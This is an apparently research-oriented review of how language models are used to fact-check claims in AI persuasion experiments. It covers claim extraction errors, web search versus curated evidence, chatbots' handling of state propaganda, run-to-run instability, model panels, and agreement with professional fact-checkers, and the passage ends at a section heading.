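VeriFact uses three language models to look for incomplete and missing facts, then rewrites or adds claims. Each model alone agreed poorly with the annotators (average kappa 0.33), so VeriFact acts on a fault if any of the three detects it. Together they found 89% of the incomplete facts and 85% of the missing ones. On answers chosen because SAFE had handled them badly, VeriFact cut the share of incomplete facts from 56.7% to 22.5% and the number of missing facts per answer from 1.22 to 0.76.

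These faults affect the final score. When people repaired incomplete claims by hand, 24.9% of them got a different verdict. Fewer were supported and more were contradicted, which suggests that the missing context had made the answers look more accurate than they were. If about 12.7% of claims are incomplete, as in the sample of 451, and a quarter of those would change verdict when repaired, then incomplete extraction affects about 3% of verdicts. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different samples. An error of that size hardly matters for an average accuracy score, but it is large compared with the 4.3% of claims that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not count as accurate.

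Other tests found fewer problems. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers, mostly on encyclopaedic subjects. All but one matched the original answer, and 397 made sense on their own. The *VetScore* team found faults in 11 of 120 text segments. Correcting them changed those segments' scores by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 across all 120.

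Those results are encouraging for informative text, but persuasive messages probably contain more rebuttals and causal arguments, which are easier to damage during extraction. Later steps cannot always repair the damage. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) points out that a verifier can reject a bad combination of extracted passages but cannot restore a passage that the extractor never selected.

### Errors particular to advocacy

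Researchers can find many extraction errors by keeping a log that shows each original sentence beside the claims extracted from it. Four errors are especially likely in persuasive messages:

| Error | Example from Carnford | Sign in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Lost hedge | "Trade may have risen slightly" becomes "trade rose" | "May", "suggests", "some" or "up to" is in the sentence but not in the claim |
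| Lost attribution | "Critics say the limit cost shops trade" becomes "the limit cost shops trade" | The sentence has "say" or "according to", but the claim names no speaker, or it contradicts the persuader's own side |
| Broken causal argument | "Injuries fell because drivers slowed down" becomes two separate facts | The sentence has "because", "so" or "led to", but no claim contains both cause and effect |
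| Repeated claim | The 30% fall appears twice | Two claims share the same subject and number |

When the extractor drops a hedge, the persuader usually looks less accurate than it was. This can bias a comparison between conditions. If researchers tell one persuader to be cautious and it writes "may" more often, the extractor has more hedges to drop, and the cautious persuader could get the lower accuracy score.

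Losing an attribution does the most harm in rebuttals, where the checker attributes to the persuader a claim that the persuader was arguing against. But keeping the attribution can let a falsehood through. If the persuader writes "experts say the limit saved 50 lives" and clearly agrees, the checker should rate both whether experts said this and whether the limit saved 50 lives. Sometimes the text does not show where an attribution ends. For example, Claimify could not determine whether a sentence beginning "According to CNN" attributed all of its claims to CNN or only the first.

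Splitting a causal argument into separate claims about the cause and the effect usually makes the persuader look more accurate, because both can be real even if one did not produce the other. Some measures of extraction quality do not detect this problem. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) discusses a sentence about a website that went offline because its database crashed. Splitting it into the crash and the outage scores perfectly on the paper's measures of splitting and of preserving names and times, although the causal link is lost.

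Counting every appearance of a claim gives repeated claims more weight in the score. If a persuader makes ten different claims, two of them false, and then repeats one of the true ones four times, the share rated false falls from 20% to 14%. A study of how many different falsehoods a persuader produces should count each claim once, but a study of what participants read might reasonably count every appearance.

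Software can do some of this checking. Tran and colleagues compare the names, dates and numbers in each sentence with those in the extracted claims. On news text, the four models they tested kept 82% to 95% of these details before any repairs. The software also flags two claims as duplicates if their similarity score is at least 0.92, where 1 means identical. Different claims can pass this threshold, since "John Smith chaired the committee" and "John Smith approved the resolution" can score about 0.94. A person should therefore review flagged pairs before deleting anything, and should read a random sample of unflagged sentences from each condition, because a word list will miss unusually worded hedges and attributions.

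## Finding evidence and turning it into an accuracy score

After extracting a list of claims, the checker has to find evidence on each one. A model without web access can check a claim such as "Road injuries in Carnford fell by 30% in the two years after the 2021 change" only against what it learned in training, which probably includes nothing about such a small town. Models in that position tend to approve what they read. In *SAGE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025) had several models judge short factual answers without searching. The models often approved wrong answers, sometimes to questions they had answered correctly themselves.

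### One query or several

SAGE (Search-AuGmented Evaluation) lets the judging model search in rounds. The model writes a query, and a search engine returns up to three snippets, each with a page's title, its address and a few lines of text. The model summarises them, notes whether they support or contradict the answer, and records what is still missing so that its next query can look for it. After three rounds, it reads all its notes and judges the answer true or false.

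In the Carnford case, a query for "Carnford 20 mph limit injuries" might return only news stories about the council's vote, leaving a checker that searches once without any figures. A checker that searches in rounds would then look for them with a second query, "Carnford road casualty statistics 2023".

Badshah and colleagues measured how much each part of the procedure adds. GPT-4o mini both wrote the answers and judged them, and three graduate researchers rated the same answers against the correct ones. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the model and the researchers' majority verdict. AmbigQA contains deliberately ambiguous questions, and HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one source.

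| Method | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| One query, snippets only | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| One query, then summary and review | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three rounds | 0.91 | 0.70 |

A single query accounts for about half of the total gain on AmbigQA and more than half on HotpotQA. Further rounds help, but agreement fell at four rounds, when redundant pages began to crowd the model's notes. Agreement also depended on the search engine. On AmbigQA, three rounds gave a kappa of 0.91 with Serper, 0.85 with Brave and 0.70 with Tavily, so a study that doesn't name its search engine omits an important detail.

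Better searching would not remove all the errors. In 100 cases where SAGE and the researchers disagreed, the most common fault (32%) was bad reasoning from accurate evidence. In another 13%, the evidence was inconclusive and the model made up a justification from its training. Misunderstood questions caused 23% of the errors and missing evidence caused 15%.

Three rounds took about 27 seconds and cost $0.0043 per answer. At that price, checking all 466,769 claims in the largest persuasion experiment would cost about $2,000. But these figures are for trivia questions, which have short, settled answers. A claim about the effect of a speed limit may need much more searching.

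### Snippets and full documents

SAGE's model reads only search snippets, not the full pages. This is fine for checking a date or a name, which a snippet usually contains, but riskier for a causal claim. A snippet from the local paper might read "injuries down 30% since new limit", while the full article adds that a bypass opened the same year, which could also explain the drop.

Full documents also have a drawback, because models are less accurate when they have more to read. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) tested commercial models on claims that each came with a source text. One model's balanced accuracy fell from 80.2% with sources under 200 words to 74.7% with sources of 800 words or more. Length may not explain the whole drop, since the long and short documents came from different mixes of datasets.

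A reasonable compromise is to use snippets to choose pages, then open those pages and give the judging model the relevant passages, along with a few sentences before and after each. Researchers should save these passages so that they can later tell whether a bad rating came from the search or the judgement.

### The PolitiFact test

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of open web search with curated evidence. The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2024. Each model received a claim and the name of whoever made it, then had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer "Not enough information".

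The main measure was macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and was averaged over the six labels. Models without search or extra evidence scored between 0.14 and 0.38.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did little better than standard models. Those that beat their standard counterparts did so by 0.06 on average. OpenAI's o1 gained the most, scoring 0.38 against GPT-4o's 0.26, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did slightly worse than plain Flash. This makes sense if the models lacked the facts, since thinking for longer does not supply them.

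For the curated condition, DeVerna and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarise about 24,000 PolitiFact articles, then gave each model the summaries that most resembled the claim. The table shows the models tested both with and without web search, using six summaries per claim.

| Model | Alone | Web search | Summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
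| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The best macro F1 for a standard model was 0.90, and the summaries raised the score by an average of 233% across all models. Web search greatly helped the two OpenAI models but not the Gemini models. With search and no summaries, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a link for only 14 of the 6,137 claims, so it may hardly have used the web. GPT-4o mini did worse with both search and summaries than with summaries alone, which suggests that extra web material can keep a small model from using good evidence.

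These scores are lower than they would be on a simpler task. Macro F1 counts a near miss, such as labelling a "True" claim "Mostly true", as a full error. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 matched PolitiFact on nearly 70% of claims when the only options were true and false, but on 10% to 47%, depending on the label, when it had to use the full scale. The models are also old by now, the newest dating from March 2025.

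### Verification or lookup

In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the database included the article on each claim being tested. The matching summary was among the six retrieved for 98% of claims, so a model could get the right label by copying it, without weighing any evidence. The experiment therefore does not quite support their conclusion that the models' main weakness is access to information, since models can map evidence to the right label once they have it.

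With six summaries, GPT-4o chose the right label for 86% of claims. The matching summary was missing for only about 2%, so for at least 12% of claims the model was given PolitiFact's verdict and still chose a different label.

The web search results also partly reflect models looking up existing fact-checks. When given no summaries, the search version of GPT-4o linked to the exact PolitiFact article for 46% of claims. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) similarly found that fact-checking sites were a main source of the evidence that other assistants cited.

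A checker's score on PolitiFact claims is a poor guide to how well it will check claims from a persuasion experiment. For PolitiFact claims, it can look up the published fact-check, which is a good method and where a professional would start too. But a persuader in an experiment writes thousands of new sentences about local budgets, old surveys and foreign case studies, and nobody has published a verdict on most of them.

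One way to separate the two skills is to hide the answers. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 3,000 PolitiFact claims and removed PolitiFact's pages from the search results. According to DeVerna and colleagues, search still improved the true-or-false verdicts. On the six-label scale, though, accuracy ranged from 0% to 86% depending on the label. Removing PolitiFact's pages does not hide every answer, because newspapers and other fact-checkers often repeat its findings.

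Another way is to question models before the fact-check exists. From February 2026, the British charity Full Fact (2026) asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about false claims just before publishing its articles on them, and again afterwards. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some models corrected themselves within days, often citing Full Fact's article, as a tool that depends on lookup would. Others stayed wrong, and in one case Grok dropped a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly stated that he was not the mayor.

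Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. Most of its examples involve images or videos. Google objected that the test used outdated models through a channel for developers. OpenAI also objected to the channel, and added that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Using links instead of images would matter much less in a study of written claims.

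*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues that shows the size of the gap more clearly. Models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had covered and 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had covered. Fact-checkers may choose narratives that are easier to disprove or have more news coverage, so the fact-checks themselves may not account for the whole difference. Still, anyone validating a checker should report its accuracy separately for claims with and without a published fact-check.

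### How search fails

Some true claims can't be found through an online search. The Carnford figure might come from a council spreadsheet that no search engine has indexed, or from a report that exists only on paper. Persuaders told to use plenty of facts are likely to produce many details like this. A checker will have difficulty telling obscure facts from invented ones, because a search finds nothing for either.

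The language of a search can also affect which evidence a checker finds. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in English and Mandarin. The chatbots repeated the claims more often in Mandarin, which NewsGuard attributes to the influence of Chinese state media on Mandarin websites. A checker rating claims about another country may need to search in more than one language.

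Abundant evidence can also mislead when sources have copied one another. Suppose a page reporting the 30% figure is three times as likely to turn up if the figure is right as if it is wrong. Starting from even odds, three independent pages would raise the odds to 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. If two of the pages copied the third, the odds would be only 3 to 1, or 75%. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE cannot discount sources that agree on something false. Hobbs and Hinson's system, GauntletScore, is designed to count evidence with a shared origin only once, but their test did not involve web search, so it barely tested this rule.

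Facts can change between the conversation and the check. Badshah and colleagues include a test question about where EMNLP, a computer science conference, takes place this year. The answer was Suzhou, China, in 2025 and is Hungary in 2026. A checker that runs in 2026 on a 2025 conversation would mark a correct answer false unless it was given the conversation's date. Researchers can provide the date and restrict the search to pages published before then, but this restriction also excludes later corrections. It is better to judge whether the claim was true on the day of the conversation, and to accept later evidence only if it concerns that day.

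Finally, someone may have planted false evidence. In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), a single fake news article among the search results changed the predictions of forecasting systems. When asked about each passage separately, four models flagged 92% to 100% of the fake articles as fabricated, but they also flagged 46% of the genuine passages, so filtering evidence this way would discard nearly half of what a fact-checker should keep. Established historical claims should be harder to attack with a fake article than forecasts, which often depend on recent events with little other coverage to compare.

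### Chatbots and state-backed falsehoods

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard that gives a better idea of how current chatbots handle planted claims. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. Each narrative became two questions, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the narrative was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with internet access. NPR collected results for the same questions from four search engines.

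The chatbots debunked the narratives in about three-quarters of their answers. Abu-Fadel reports that they failed to challenge the falsehood at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%). The search engines failed on 18 of 120 first pages of results (15%), meaning that every relevant link on the page repeated the falsehood.

That leaves nearly a fifth of the chatbots' answers in between. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, when the source was a video impersonating the magazine. The answer didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that there was no official confirmation. A checker that reasoned this way might have given the story a 60 on a scale from 0 to 100.

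The result is encouraging, but every narrative in the test was false, so a chatbot that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The test measures something close to sensitivity (the share of false claims a checker rejects) but does not measure specificity (the share of true claims it accepts), which matters more when most of a persuader's claims are accurate. NewsGuard had also written a fact-check of every narrative, and the chatbots may have found some of those online.

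Sources had some influence on the results. NPR found that the chatbots mostly cited state-aligned sites about as often as search engines listed them. Such sites appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones.

Recognising a falsehood and finding the truth are partly separate skills. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots with web search on 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories. On questions with a false premise, the chatbot that detected the most false premises (80%) ranked second in accuracy. The most accurate chatbot detected 59% but was better at finding the right information. This is a reason for persuasion studies to judge a checker by its final ratings rather than by how sceptical its explanations sound.

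The explanations need checking too. Research from Washington University in St. Louis, cited by both NPR and Abu-Fadel, found that the cited pages did not support about 11% of the factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. A link beside a verdict does not prove that the page supports it, so someone should check a random sample of the linked pages.

### "No support found" and "false"

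A search that finds no support for a claim is evidence against it, but often weak evidence. The evidence is weaker when the search was less likely to find support if the claim were true.

Suppose 95% of a persuader's claims are accurate. The checker finds support for 90% of the accurate claims and, by mistake, for 5% of the false ones. Among 1,000 claims, the checker finds no support for 95 of the 950 accurate claims and about 48 of the 50 false ones, so two-thirds of the claims without support are accurate. If the claims are more obscure and the checker finds support for only half of the accurate ones, that proportion rises to 91%.

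If one condition of an experiment encourages obscure detail, counting obscure claims as false will make that condition look less accurate, even if every detail is correct.

It is better to use three labels (supported, contradicted and not enough evidence) and to report the count for each. Suppose the checker finds support for 85 of 100 claims, contradicts five and finds too little evidence on the other ten. The share of false claims is then between 5% and 15%, assuming the other verdicts are right. Leaving out the ten gives 5.6%, which is a fair estimate only if they are false as often as the other 90.

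The models in the PolitiFact test were poor at using the third label, "Not enough information." When the matching summary was missing from what they had retrieved, they tended to pick a verdict anyway. Researchers can avoid relying on the model to judge whether it has enough evidence by requiring it to quote the passage that supports or contradicts the claim. If it has no passage to quote, the software assigns the third label automatically.

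### Labels, scores and cut-offs

A model that scores accuracy from 0 to 100 can rate "injuries fell by 30%" as nearly right when the true figure is 27%, whereas a model limited to binary labels has to mark it true or false. Scores also make it easier to detect small differences in average accuracy between conditions.

Numeric scores have the disadvantage of no fixed meaning, especially near the middle of the scale. PolitiFact's labels come with definitions. In the version DeVerna and colleagues gave their models, "Half true" means partly accurate but missing important details or taking things out of context. A prompt for a 0–100 score can attach such definitions to points on the scale and have the model record missing evidence separately.

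To report a share of false claims, researchers then need a cut-off. Suppose a checker gives ten claims these scores:

95, 90, 90, 85, 80, 70, 50, 45, 35, 20

The mean score is 66. If a score of 50 or less counts as inaccurate, four of the ten claims (40%) are inaccurate. If only scores below 40 count as false, the same evidence and ratings give a figure of 20%.

The cut-off can even decide which of two persuaders looks more truthful. Call the persuader above A, and suppose that a second one, B, has these scores:

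95, 95, 95, 90, 90, 85, 80, 30, 0, 0

| | Persuader A | Persuader B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 66 | 66 |
| Scores of 50 or less | 40% | 30% |
| Scores below 40 | 20% | 30% |

A looks worse with the first cut-off and B looks worse with the second, but their mean scores are the same. B makes fewer doubtful claims, but two of its claims are completely made up. Published studies, including the large UK experiment and the later conspiracy experiments, have used different cut-offs, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Researchers should choose a cut-off before seeing the results and publish the full distribution of scores so that readers can apply a different one.

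### Running the checker more than once

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a claim that scores 48 on one run and 53 on the next will be classified differently each time if the cut-off is 50. HealthDay (2026) reported on a study led by Mesut Cicek of Washington State University in which ChatGPT alternated between "true" and "false" when asked the same question ten times.

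In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from published marketing and management research was true. They used GPT-3.5 in 2024 and GPT-5 mini, a small and cheap model, in 2025. The description of the procedure doesn't mention web search, so the models probably had to guess the studies' results from general knowledge, which is a different task from judging a claim against evidence.

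GPT-5 mini was right 80% of the time. It gave the same answer in all ten runs for 86.8% of the hypotheses, and for 13.9% of all hypotheses that answer was wrong. These consistent mistakes make up about 70% of its wrong answers. Taking the majority verdict of the ten runs would have raised its accuracy to 82% at most.

The bigger problem was a bias toward answering "true". The model was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the original studies had failed to support. Its overall accuracy was 80%, which is possible only if at least 76% of the hypotheses were supported, so answering "true" every time would have scored almost as well or better. Cicek and colleagues adjust for chance by assuming that a guesser would be right half the time, which lowers the 80% to 60%. If chance agreement is instead calculated from the actual mix of answers, Cohen's kappa is at most about 0.23.

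Fact-checks are worth repeating on a sample of claims, preferably in two ways, though repetition cannot remove such a bias. Rerunning only the final judgement on saved evidence shows how much the model's verdicts vary. Rerunning the whole process, including the search, also captures variation from new queries and changing search results.

Researchers who score a claim over several runs must also decide how to combine the scores. If a claim scores 20, 60 and 60, the mean is 47, which fails a cut-off of 50, but the median is 60, which passes.

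### Panels of models

Using several different models should help more than repeating one, provided they make different mistakes. Hobbs and Hinson recently tested this idea with GauntletScore, a system their company sells, which combines three models from different providers. Two of these, Readers A and B, are fast "decision models", which answer fixed questions with a probability instead of writing text. Reader C is a slower general-purpose model, which the system skips when A and B both find a claim supported with high confidence. The system starts from even odds and adjusts them with each answer, but it counts evidence against a claim only if two readers agree.

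In November 2026 they ran the system on LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark of 29,320 claims that each come with a source document. Web search was off, so the results measure only the system's judgement. The panel's balanced accuracy was 79.5%, level with the best single model on the public leaderboard. The next table compares the panel with its individual members on a sample of 2,992 claims.

| | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
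|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Reader A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Reader B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Reader C | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

The panel's lead over Reader C was not statistically significant. If the three readers made independent mistakes, a simple majority vote among them would have a balanced accuracy of about 88%. The panel reached only 80%, which suggests that the readers mostly fail on the same claims, though some of the benchmark's human labels may also be wrong.

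The rule for counting evidence matters as much as the number of models. Requiring two readers to agree before rejecting a claim protects accurate claims but lets through more unsupported ones than Reader C did alone. That suits an editor who doesn't want false alarms. Researchers looking for a persuader's falsehoods might instead have a person check any claim that even one reader objects to.

Agreement between models can also save human effort. Readers A and B both confidently accepted 5,911 claims in the full test, and 98.7% of those claims were supported. Researchers could spend most of their fact-checking budget on the claims where models disagree. They would still need to check some of the claims where models agree, because the other 1.3% were unsupported.

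## How closely professional fact-checkers agree with models and with one another

Professional fact-checkers often disagree with one another, so a model's agreement with them should be judged against how often they agree among themselves. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) cites a study in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, matched professionals about 54% of the time. In the same study, the professionals matched one another only 64% of the time.

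### Why professionals disagree

Two professionals may check the message about Carnford's speed limit differently. If they choose their own claims, one might check the fall in injuries and the other the effect on shops. If both check the sentence "Road injuries then fell by 30% in two years because drivers slowed down", one may rate mainly the figure and the other mainly the cause. One may ask the council for its records, while the other finds nothing online and calls the claim unverifiable. If the real fall was 27%, they have to choose between labels such as "mostly true" and "half true", which people use differently.

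Similar differences turn up in published fact-checks. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, used software to match claims across 22,349 articles by two American organisations, Snopes and PolitiFact. Only 749 of Snopes's 11,639 claims (6.4%) had a match at PolitiFact. The two gave identical ratings to 521 of the 749, or 69.6%. Merging "mostly true" with "true" and "mostly false" with "false" raised agreement only to 74.2%. The researchers then read the 228 claims with different ratings to find out why they differed:

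| Reason | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different rating systems | 98 | Snopes has labels such as "Satire" and "Miscaptioned" |
| Different focus | 59 | Snopes rated a 21% pay rise for Congress "False"; PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" because office budgets had gone up |
| Slightly different claims | 57 | One checked whether five people died in the Capitol riot, the other whether "only one person" died that day |
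| Other, including timing | 14 | The two organisations checked a claim at different times |

After allowing for such differences, Lee and colleagues count one real contradiction, which Penn State describes as a dispute over whether the presidential candidate Ben Carson made a particular remark. This is good evidence that the two organisations rarely reach opposite conclusions about the same facts. But it would be unfair to hold a checker to that standard unless someone also reviews its disagreements and discounts those with a similar explanation.

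The raw 70% slightly understates agreement among professional fact-checkers, who in an experiment would use the same scale and see the same wording. Excluding the 155 claims where the labels or wording differed raises agreement to 88%. That figure is probably too high, because such claims were excluded only when the organisations disagreed.

Much of the disagreement comes from ratings near the middle of the scale. Lim compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker on statements from the 2016 presidential campaign, and an early version of the study reported "completely opposite ratings" for 14 of 70 statements. Poynter (2017) objected that the study had split each scale into a true half and a false half, so "half true" and "mostly false" counted as opposites. Neither organisation had called a statement entirely true when the other called it mostly or totally false. A persuasion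 study that splits scores at 50 can create the same problem, because a claim that a professional scores 55 and the automated checker scores 45 would count as a disagreement.

According to Lee and colleagues' review, Lim found that the two organisations agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but less often on statements in between. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found much the same for Donald Trump's false and misleading statements. The *Post* and PolitiFact agreed almost completely on the basic verdict but only moderately on how deceptive a statement was.

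Agreement also depends on the subject. In another study that Lee and colleagues review, three fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt. Persuasion experiments tend to use policy questions, which are more like the debt question.

### Grok, Perplexity and three professionals

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), the source of the 54% figure, is the largest study so far of people using language models to check facts. It covers 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users sent between February and September 2025 to Grok and to Perplexity, an AI search tool with its own bot on the site. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events. Republicans were more likely to ask Grok, and Democrats to ask Perplexity. In a survey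 experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies.

To measure the bots' accuracy, the researchers compared them with human fact-checkers on a sample of posts. The paper has since gone through several versions. The current one, from September 2026, has the title *Fact-checking using AI* and two more authors, Lin and Pennycook. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, give its main figures:

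| | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the sample | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with professionals | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Agreement among professionals | 64.0% | 59.3% |
| Gap | 9.5 points | 1.4 points |

In the February version, Perplexity agreed with the professionals 57.7% of the time, and both it and Grok agreed with them significantly less often than the professionals agreed with one another. In the September version, Grok agreed with the professionals almost as often as they agreed with one another. More than half of the narrowing came from a 4.7-point fall in the professionals' agreement with one another, while Grok's agreement with them rose by 3.4 points.

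The larger sample is the most likely explanation. With 100 posts, sampling error on the professionals' agreement is at least six points in either direction, so a drop of 4.7 points is within that range. If the 188 posts include the original 100, the professionals agreed only about 54% of the time on the new ones, which must have been harder or vaguer. Part of Grok's rise could also come from a change in which Grok system the researchers counted. Wack and Warren attribute the newer figure to Grok-3, and the February version of the paper had already reported that the public bot and the models behind it can perform differently.

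When Renault and colleagues queried Grok through its API, which lets software send questions directly to a model, it agreed with the professionals more often than the Grok bot did, and its agreement with them was not significantly different from their agreement with one another. Persuasion experiments also run their fact-checking models through an API, usually with a careful prompt, so the API result is a better guide to how those models perform. It doesn't show that Grok and the professionals were equally good, because a difference of several points could easily go undetected in a sample of 100 posts.

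Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, reports from the paper's first version that the bots judged as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes, X's volunteer fact-checking system, had judged misleading. Some of these disagreements may not be errors by either side. Wack and Warren had a language model sort 171 notes that X displayed on posts Grok had judged true. Of these notes, 57% said the central claim was false, but 37% objected to something else, such as the framing or missing context.

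### How high agreement can go

It is tempting to treat the professionals' 59.3% as the most a model could achieve, but a model can do better by siding with the majority. Three professionals form three pairs, and the rating scale for the 188 posts had three labels (true, false and uncertain), so there are only three possible patterns for each post:

| Professionals' verdicts | Pairs that agree | Most professionals a model can match |
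|---|---|---|
| All the same | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Two the same | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| All different | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

If a, b and c are the shares of posts with each pattern, from top to bottom, the professionals' agreement H and the model's highest possible agreement M are:

H = a + b/3

M = a + 2b/3 + c/3

The professionals agreed with one another 59.3% of the time on average (H), so the highest average agreement a model could reach with them (M) is between 73% and 80%, depending on how often all three gave different verdicts. Grok's 57.9% is well below that limit, but about what one more professional would be expected to reach.

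The professionals' agreement with one another was also modest. If they used the three labels equally often, they would agree on a third of posts by chance, and their 59.3% agreement would correspond to a kappa of only 0.39.

### When models agree with each other

Models are much cheaper than professionals, so researchers sometimes test one model against another. In a study of which posts people doubt, Wack and Warren collected 47,899 questions that X users asked Grok in January and February 2026. They drew 200 cases in which Grok had answered "true", 200 "false" and 200 "mixed", and had Perplexity's search model judge each post's central claim without seeing Grok's answer.

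| Grok's verdict | Perplexity: accurate | Inaccurate | Mixed | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 149 | 28 | 2 | 21 |
| False | 36 | 142 | 0 | 22 |
| Mixed | 100 | 67 | 3 | 30 |

Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts (149 of 177) and 79.8% of its "false" verdicts (142 of 178), excluding cases that Perplexity called mixed or could not resolve. Both rates are far higher than the 57.9% agreement between Grok and the professional fact-checkers, but Wack and Warren explain that the two comparisons measure different things.

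One difference is how the comparisons treat the middle category. The professionals could answer "uncertain", and every mismatch involving that label counted as a disagreement with Grok. Perplexity was instructed to ignore loose wording and missing context, and the headline figures exclude Grok's mixed verdicts. Including those verdicts, and weighting each type of verdict by its share of all answered posts, lowers agreement to about two-thirds. Renault and colleagues found that the two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts both had rated, and that one answered "true" and the other "false" on 13.6%.

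Middle categories cause disagreement even in much simpler tasks. Two people who only had to record the verdict in each of 100 Grok replies, using four categories, agreed on 84%. They agreed on 99% of the 72 replies that both coded as either true or false.

The more serious difference is that models can make the same mistakes. Grok and Perplexity agreed on 82% of the posts, counting only true and false verdicts. Exactly one of them was wrong on each of the other 18%, so their average error rate was at least 9%. Any posts that both got wrong would raise that rate, but, as with SAFE and its human raters, these errors can't be detected from agreement alone.

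The same arithmetic applies to a model and a professional, but their mistakes are less likely to coincide than those of two models. Two models may have learned from similar text and may find the same misleading page when they search. A professional can phone the council, read a report that exists only on paper, or notice that three news stories come from one press release. A professional's verdict can still be wrong, but it is also closer to what researchers want to know.

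Disagreement between models is more informative, because it proves that at least one verdict needs rechecking. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026) gave five leading models with web search 997 claims from users of their company's fact-checking service. All five models chose the same label on a five-point scale from "True" to "False" for only 37% of the claims. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from 49% to 76%, so some pairs agreed much less often than Snopes and PolitiFact did, although the two comparisons used different claims.

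Most of the disagreements were small. At least two models were two or more steps apart on 23% of claims, and on 3% one chose "True" while another chose "False". All five models agreed about half the time when most chose "True" or "False", but only 5% to 11% of the time when most chose one of the labels in between. Some of the disagreement is a matter of style, since Gemini used "Mostly True" for 7% of claims and Perplexity's model used it for 28%.

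The models' stated confidence did little to identify these cases, because they rated their confidence 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76% of their answers. The study has no human ratings, so it can't show which model was right.

### From social media posts to an AI's arguments

Middle labels should also cause trouble in persuasion studies, because arguments contain many claims that are partly true or depend on interpretation. Using a model through its API with a clear prompt should still be an advantage, but the percentages will probably differ.

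People ask Grok about posts they doubt, and of the posts it judged either true or false, it called 51.4% true. A persuader's claims are usually accurate at a much higher rate, and percentage agreement tends to be high when false claims are rare. A persuasion study could therefore report 90% agreement with a checker that is no better than a bot with 58% agreement on X.

Posts are also harder to check in some ways than claims extracted from a persuader's message. Posts may depend on an image, a joke or an event from the same morning, whereas extracted claims should make sense on their own and often concern older facts. But published fact-checks cover claims that a professional thought worth checking and possible to check. A persuader's claims aren't selected that way, so professionals may agree less about them than Snopes and PolitiFact agree about the claims they both check.

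Persuasion studies often score claims from 0 to 100 and report agreement as a correlation. In the large UK experiment, the correlation between the checker's scores and those of professionals was 0.84. Three professionals who rated a set of news articles had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. These figures don't show whether the UK checker outperformed professionals, because the material was different and correlations tend to be higher when claims range from plainly true to plainly false.

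The safest standard for judging a model's agreement with professional fact-checkers is how closely the professionals agree with one another on the study's own claims. At least two professionals, and preferably three, should rate the same claims as the model, with the same wording, scale and date. Researchers can then use the same statistic to calculate agreement among the professionals and between the professionals and the model.

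### Disputed claims

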